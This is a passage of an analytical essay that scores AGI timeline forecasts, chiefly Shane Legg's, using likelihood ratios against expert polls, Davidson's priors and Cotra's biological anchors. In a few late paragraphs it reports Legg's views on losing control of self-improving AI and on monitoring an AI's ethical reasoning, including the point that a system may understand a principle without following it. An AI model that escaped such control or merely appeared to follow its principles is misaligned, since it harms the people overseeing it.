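| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Public talk about AI policy | September 2025 | Missed in general, and probably at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | The same talk | March 2026 | Missed |
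| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | Company target, announced with a restructuring | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own grading |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | The same announcement | March 2028 | Open |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | AI capable of very small discoveries in 2026 | Policy recommendations | End of 2026 | Met, and far too cautious |

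## How much a prediction that comes true on time should count

Suppose AGI arrives between the start of 2027 and the end of 2031, on a definition that Legg and his critics both accept. DeepMind's twenty-year project will have finished more or less on time, and people will want to know what else its founders predicted. It is worth working out now how much credit the founders would deserve, because few people will want to do the calculation afterwards.

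### What the odds would be

An outcome supports one forecast over another if the first gave it a higher probability. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If one weather forecaster gave a 60% chance of rain on Saturday and another gave 20%, rain favours the first by a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that rain favours neither.

Nobody attached probabilities to the phrase "20-year project", so the calculation has to use Legg's two log-normal forecasts. A natural rival is the expert poll of 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the combined dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Counting from January 2013 to the middle of each year, these are waits of 9.5, 27.5 and 62.5 years. No log-normal curve passes through all three points, because the lower half implies a spread of 0.83 and the upper half 0.64, but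 a curve with the average spread, 0.735, comes close. The window then begins after 14 years and ends after 19, and the chance of arrival inside it is

Φ(ln(19/27.5)/0.735) − Φ(ln(14/27.5)/0.735) = 30.7% − 17.9% = 12.8%,

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. The same calculation gives 28.0% for Legg's 2009 forecast and 16.5% for his 2011 forecast. The table extends it to other arrival dates, with ratios worked out from the unrounded figures.

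| AGI arrives | Legg, 2009 | Legg, 2011 | Expert poll | Ratio of 2009 version to poll | Ratio of 2011 version to poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 47% | 45% | 18% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 2027 to 2031 | 28% | 16% | 13% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 2032 to 2036 | 15% | 12% | 12% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| After 2036 | 10% | 27% | 57% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A reader can use a ratio by multiplying it by the odds she gave beforehand. If she thought there was a 20% chance that Legg's forecast was a better guide than the poll, her odds were 1 to 4. If AGI arrives in the window, the 2009 version's ratio changes those odds to 2.2 to 4, or 35%, while the 2011 version's ratio raises her 20% only to 24%. A reader who started at 50% would end at 69% with the 2009 version or 56% with the 2011 version.

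So a success should make people somewhat more confident in Legg, but not enough to convince someone who doubted him. The reader who started at 20% would need six independent successes, each with the larger ratio, to pass 95%, which would take Legg 120 years at twenty years per prediction.

The ratios are small partly because Legg sensibly spread his probability over many years. But even a forecaster who had been certain of the window would get a ratio of only 7.8 against the poll, because the experts gave it a 13% chance. The two distributions overlap considerably, which people tend to forget when they compare the middle dates, 2028 and 2040.

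Legg's forecast has also already lost some support. If AGI doesn't arrive in the last weeks of 2026, the experts will have been right to give more probability to later years, and a reader who began with 50% confidence in the 2009 version of Legg's forecast should be down to about 39%. An arrival in the following five years would then favour Legg by a factor of 3.4, but part of that would only offset the earlier loss.

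### Better than whom?

The choice of rival changes the result a good deal. The most-cited researchers in the poll gave later dates than the other respondents, and a rough curve through their answers puts about 8% on the window. That raises Legg's ratios to about 3.5 and 2. (AI Impacts prints the combined dates for this group too, apparently by mistake, so the curve uses the figures that Müller and Bostrom published.)

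Legg's prediction looks even better when compared with a much more sceptical forecast. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI. He put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, with other reasonable inputs giving 1% to 18%.

The simplest answer is Laplace's rule, which treats each year as a trial and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After 64 failed years, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance over the sixteen years to 2036 is about 20%. Davidson thought this far too high, because the rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year. Starting from a first-year chance of 1 in 300 instead gives 4% by 2036. Allowing for the rapid growth in research staff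 and computing power raises the figure to about 8%.

Davidson's 8%, spread evenly over the years it covers, gives AGI a 2.5% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2031. He was writing in 2021, so a fair comparison also requires updating Legg's forecasts on AGI not having arrived by then, which raises their chances for the window to 31% and 20%. These are about 12 and 8 times Davidson's figure, so AGI arriving in the window would be fairly strong evidence for Legg's forecasts over Davidson's, though it was only weak evidence for them over the poll.

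These larger figures overstate the credit Legg deserves, though. Davidson meant his number as a starting point for people to adjust with more detailed evidence, and he required AGI to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The poll is a fairer comparison because its respondents could use everything they knew and answered at about the same time as Legg, but they were asked about a machine that could do most human professions. If a system passes Legg's test for minimal AGI but can't do a plumber's job, the event in the poll won't have happened, and the ratios in the table won't apply.

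### Finding a prophet afterwards

The calculation assumes that somebody chose Legg first and then waited to see what happened. People usually look for someone who predicted an event only after it has happened.

Armstrong and Sotala's database contains 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Suppose none of the predictors knew anything, and each picked a year at random from the same century. A five-year window around AGI's arrival covers 5% of that century, so each predictor would have a 5% chance of landing in it. The chance that all 95 would miss is 0.95^95, or 0.8%, so there is a more than 99% chance that at least one could claim to have seen AGI coming. On average, nearly five could.

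Suppose that one of the 95 had insight that gave her a 50% chance of naming a year in the window. The expected number of successes is then 0.5 from her and 4.7 from the other 94. If a journalist picks one of the 95 at random and finds that the prediction came true, the chance that he has picked her is 0.5/5.2, or about 10%. If ten of the 95 had such insight, the chance that he has picked one of them would be 54%. How much a success should impress him depends on how common insight is among predictors, and he can't learn that by interviewing only the successful ones.

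Legg has a decent answer to this objection. His readers were arguing about his forecast in 2009, and anyone who names him as a test case in December 2026 is still choosing before the result is known. But some selection has already happened. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), Patel brought up the old blog post and remarked that the date no longer looked unreasonable if the trends continued. Interviewers don't often seek out people who predicted AGI for 2015. Legg is also well known because DeepMind did well, which it might not have if AI had developed slowly. A fairer test would score everyone who published a dated prediction at about the same time, including those who chose 2015 or 2070.

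### Agreement among friends

If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil and Tyler will be able to take credit along with Legg, since Kurzweil named that year and Tyler's estimate agreed with Legg's. If the three forecasts were independent and each had a ratio of 2.2, their combined ratio would be about 10. If two of the forecasters had copied the third, the combined ratio would still be 2.2.

Legg told Patel that Kurzweil's book had convinced him that computers would keep getting exponentially more powerful for decades and that the amount of data would grow just as fast, so his forecast is presumably only partly independent of Kurzweil's. His colleagues' agreement is worth even less as separate evidence. Legg told TIME that he would talk to people about how soon AGI could arrive to see how comfortable they were with an idea many found "completely bonkers", because he thought this was an important quality.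 A founder who looks for this quality will end up with colleagues who find his dates plausible.

People who know the same argument can still reach different forecasts, however. Most of the people Müller and Bostrom polled at AGI conferences must have known Kurzweil's argument, yet their median date was 2040, while Legg made a different judgement from much the same material. Deciding whom to believe also takes skill, since most AI researchers who had heard of Kurzweil didn't believe him. But if Legg's main achievement was to recognise a good argument, his success would be stronger evidence for that argument than for his reliability as a forecaster. Other people could then use the argument without having to trust him about anything else.

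### Predicting what you are about to build

DeepMind's founders were trying to build the technology they made predictions about. A person who predicts a fire and then lights one has shown no skill at prediction, and a critic could say much the same of a company that predicts AGI and spends twenty years trying to build it.

Legg told Patel, "I think we have accelerated capabilities," but he found it very hard to say what would have happened without DeepMind. The company had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image collection that drew a lot of investment into the field. But its Go program, AlphaGo, changed some people's minds, and DeepMind could take on bigger projects than most university groups. Legg thought much of this would have happened before long anyway, because researchers about to publish something often find that another group has had nearly the same idea.

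His account may understate DeepMind's effect because it leaves out the competitors the company provoked. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he did not want Google and DeepMind to control AGI, and OpenAI later started the commercial race by releasing ChatGPT.

The table shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 but would have arrived in 2034 without DeepMind. If Legg's forecast was about a world without DeepMind, the relevant date is 2034, and the 2009 version's ratio for that date is only 1.2. A four-year effect would remove most of the credit.

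But Legg's forecast probably wasn't about such a world. It depended on somebody using cheap computing power to look for better algorithms, and DeepMind was one of the groups that did. A company also can't make AGI arrive just by deciding to build it. Markram was just as determined to simulate a human brain, with far more public money than DeepMind had at the start, and he failed because the necessary knowledge didn't exist. If AGI arrives on time, the founders will at least have judged correctly that it was feasible in about twenty years. The comparison with arson is unfair because lighting a fire doesn't require that kind of judgment.

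### Whether Legg had the right reasons

A bad argument can lead to an accurate date, and if it does, the success is no reason to trust the argument's next conclusion. Legg wrote down enough of his reasoning for others to check it.

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he looked to the brain for help because he had concluded that the algorithms were now the main problem. He thought neuroscientists were uncovering "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". In particular, the brain seemed to learn from rewards by temporal difference learning, a method already used in machine learning, in which a system keeps correcting its predictions of future reward. Leading experts told him they already had a pretty good idea of how this part of the brain worked. He argued in the comments that each such hint greatly reduced the number of designs AGI researchers would have to consider.

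AI then developed rather differently. In 2017 researchers at Google, outside DeepMind, published the transformer, a type of neural network that can learn from enormous quantities of text. OpenAI built larger and larger transformers and trained them to predict the next word. DeepMind's leaders tended to dismiss this as brute force, underestimated how far it would go, and fell behind for a while. DeepMind announced its first very large language model, Gopher, in December 2021, a year and a half after OpenAI's GPT-3.

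Hassabis told Patel in 2024 that the founders had bet on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), search and deep learning because these methods were general and needed little hand-written knowledge. He admitted that they couldn't have predicted every development. His account seems fair. Deep learning was the right bet, and reinforcement learning has become important again for training models to reason. But the most important step in between came from other people, and DeepMind was slow to follow it up.

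Legg has a better claim to have foreseen language models than his blog suggests. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he discussed testing a machine's intelligence by how well it could compress text or fill in missing words, which is close to how developers now train language models. The idea came from his work with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose theoretical agent AIXI combines an ideal predictor of sequences with search and a reward signal. No real computer could run AIXI, but Legg told Patel that the theory implies that building a superb predictor solves much of the problem of AGI. He thought language models were providing evidence for this.

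A test of intelligence is not a plan for building it. If Legg had been confident in 2010 that text prediction would bring most of the progress in AI, DeepMind would have been an odd company to start, since it spent its first years training programs to play Atari games. It is much easier now to see the importance of the part of his thesis about text prediction.

Legg gave another argument in the same interview, and it is his best. As computing power and data grow, algorithms that can use both become more valuable, so more people look for them. Better algorithms make the computers and data more valuable, which attracts more investment. Legg thought that in the 2020s developers could train models on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually make AGI possible.

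This argument doesn't depend on knowing which algorithm will work, just as someone can predict that floodwater will reach a village without knowing which lane it will come down. The events of the past decade fit the argument very well, much better than they fit the one from neuroscience. But the 2009 post doesn't mention the growth of training data or the comparison with a human lifetime. Legg says he had worked all this out by about 2001, and he may well have, but he said so after language models had made the argument look good. A scorer should give more weight to the reasons he wrote down at the time, some of which were good and some bad.

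### Can computing power date AGI at all?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that nobody can get a date for AGI from a graph of computing power. He wrote the argument as an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, the real Moravec had estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 calculations per second. He worked out that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and expected human-level AI at about that time.

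Computers reached the speed Moravec predicted by the date he gave. Yudkowsky says this happened in 2008, but the TOP500 list shows that Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed that speed in 2002, so Moravec's hardware prediction was if anything too cautious. His prediction about AI was still at least sixteen years too early.

In Yudkowsky's view, the date AGI arrives depends on three things. The first is how much computing power is available, which people can plot and extrapolate. The second is how fast researchers learn about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI requires at any given level of knowledge, which people know almost nothing about. The more researchers understand, the less computing power they need. If any one of the three is unknown, the prediction is unreliable, even if the graph of available computing power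 is good.

Yudkowsky was confident that someone would build AGI eventually, because the human brain proves that the problem has a solution, but he objected to giving dates more than about two years ahead. He pointed out that people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but almost nobody got the timing right. He also conceded that a prediction of 2010 could be right even if the argument for it was bad.

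A forecaster can allow for ignorance by widening her forecast, but only if she knows roughly how large her ignorance is. If the computing power that AGI needs is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, and the available power grows tenfold every two years, the date is uncertain by six years, which is tolerable. By giving a 90% interval of nineteen years, Legg claimed to know a lot about Yudkowsky's second and third factors, a weakness Shulman had already found.

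### Cotra's biological anchors

The best test of this dispute is a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra explicitly estimated all three factors. She used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One anchor started from the computing power of a human brain. Another, at the extreme, counted every calculation in every animal brain throughout evolution, about 10^45 operations. She averaged the anchors, giving more weight to the plausible ones, and then estimated when developers could afford that much computation. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

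Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Ajeya Cotra's inputs with later data. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computing would fall. The strange anchors added little error because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%.

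Growth rates compound, so this error made the date badly wrong. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, it explains why effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600. Algorithms alone account for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's later version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

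Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this input. It came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every sixteen months. That is an efficiency gain of about 70% a year, but she used a lower rate because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task might be unusually fast. Later research found instead that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier, where researchers haven't yet found the easy ways to reduce computation.

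Cotra's critics did fairly well, though none was right about everything. Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make her calculation irrelevant, and according to Astral Codex Ten none had by early 2026. But he had also argued that her date was probably too late, because researchers would find a better method first if existing ones were going to take until the 2050s. Her date does now look too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist said the elaborate model depended on one or two uncertain numbers, but he thought the important one was the growth of computing power and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research came closest. He suspected that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed and that her model was overconfident because it used single values for its main inputs. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters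 now expect.

One reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra might have started from her conclusion. The reader suggested that social pressure made a date in the 2050s seem respectable, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. Someone replied that she had little freedom to adjust that figure because she had used the only suitable study available. The reader then pointed out that Cotra made about five changes to the model when she brought her date forward in 2022, and none was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. She therefore had other ways to get an earlier date. This doesn't prove that social pressure affected her, but it shows that a detailed model leaves plenty of room for judgement.

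A more technical comment by David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, supports Yudkowsky's worry about the third factor. Cotra had estimated the efficiency of AI algorithms in 2020 relative to the brain using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph noted that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure the state of machine learning in 2020.

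This history should make people more cautious about crediting Legg. Cotra used much better data than he had in 2009, showed all her working, and still seems to have missed by about twenty years because of one growth rate. Legg had no figure for that rate. If he turns out to be right, his general optimism about algorithms will have been more accurate than her careful estimate, but it is hard to tell whether that was judgement or luck, since an equally vague optimist in 1988 would have agreed with Moravec.

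### What the success would say about other claims

The founders of DeepMind also have views about what will happen after AGI arrives. Correctly predicting the date is weaker evidence for those views than it seems, even for closely related claims.

Legg takes seriously the danger that companies will lose control of some very advanced AI system. Suppose a reader therefore puts the chance of this at 40% if he is a good forecaster and 30% if he is an ordinary one. She first considers the two equally likely, so her overall estimate is 35%. If AGI arrives in the window and she treats the ratio of 2.2 as evidence of his general ability, her confidence that he is a good forecaster rises from 50% to 69%, and her estimate of the danger rises to 37%.

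Legg has made no dated forecast about superintelligence that could gain credibility if his AGI forecast came true on time. In 2011 he suspected that human engineers would first make a human-level system much more capable, and that it would then be likely to improve itself. He said this self-improvement could be very fast or impossible. Correct timing for AGI would not help settle that question, because the growth of computing power up to the human level tells us little about how hard the next stage is.

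Legg was equally uncertain about safety. When asked in 2011 about the chance of human extinction within something like a year of human-level AI, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. By 2023 he had a proposal. He told Patel that an AI should reason step by step about the ethics of its options, as a careful person would, while people check its reasoning. Patel objected that a system can understand an ethical principle without following it. Legg answered that people would have to specify the principles and keep checking. Whether that would work on a system cleverer than its examiners does not depend on when such a system arrives.

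An accurate date would still give people a reason to act sooner on the founders' warnings, because there would be less time to find out whether they're right about the dangers. Constantin reports that when Legg, Hassabis and their Google colleague James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026, their opening essay listed cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns, along with a possible loss of control over future systems that improve themselves.

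AI's economic effects depend on many things that the founders know no more about than other people, such as how quickly firms reorganise and what regulators allow. In 2024 Patel suggested to Hassabis that anyone shown his company's latest model five years earlier would have expected it to take over a lot of work, but it hadn't. Hassabis replied that it was early days and that the models still lacked planning and long-term memory. He may have been right, but the exchange shows how easily people can foresee an ability and misjudge its consequences. According to Kanchwala, Hassabis now says AGI could transform scientific research first, particularly physics. A correct date for AGI would do little to help us judge that claim, since much of physics has to wait for experiments.

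Specific technical predictions are better evidence for judging claims about method than whether the forecast date proves right. In 2023 Legg told Patel that language models were giving the first answer they produced and needed to reason in steps. Less than a year later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to do roughly that. Legg also said that models lacked a kind of memory between the text in front of them and what they had slowly learnt in training, and developers were still struggling with this at the end of 2025. He was less successful in predicting that people would remember multimodality, the ability to handle images and video as well as text, as the next landmark, since the reasoning models now look more important. More predictions like these, which are specific and can be checked quickly, would help readers decide whether to trust his technical judgement.

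### If AGI is a few years late

If AGI arrives between 2032 and 2036, that will be almost no evidence for or against Legg's forecasts compared with the poll, because the ratios for those years are 1.2 and 1.0. In 2034, for instance, his median of 2028 and the experts' median of 2040 would each be six years off. Many people will still say that DeepMind's founders were wrong, and the twenty-year project will have overrun.

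A longer delay would count for much more, especially against his 2009 forecast. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, that will favour the experts over the 2009 forecast by more than five to one, but over the 2011 forecast by only about two to one.

The cause of the delay matters too. If researchers spend the early 2030s looking for a missing idea, then Legg was too optimistic about algorithms, and people should trust his technical judgement less. If governments or companies deliberately slow down, the delay will be weak evidence of how hard the problem was. The 2009 forecast would still be late, but Legg could reasonably argue that the slowdown left the 2011 version untested, since it assumed favourable political development. Such a slowdown is plausible. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow their releases of the most advanced models without pausing them, and Constantin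 reports that Legg thought the idea "worth considering".
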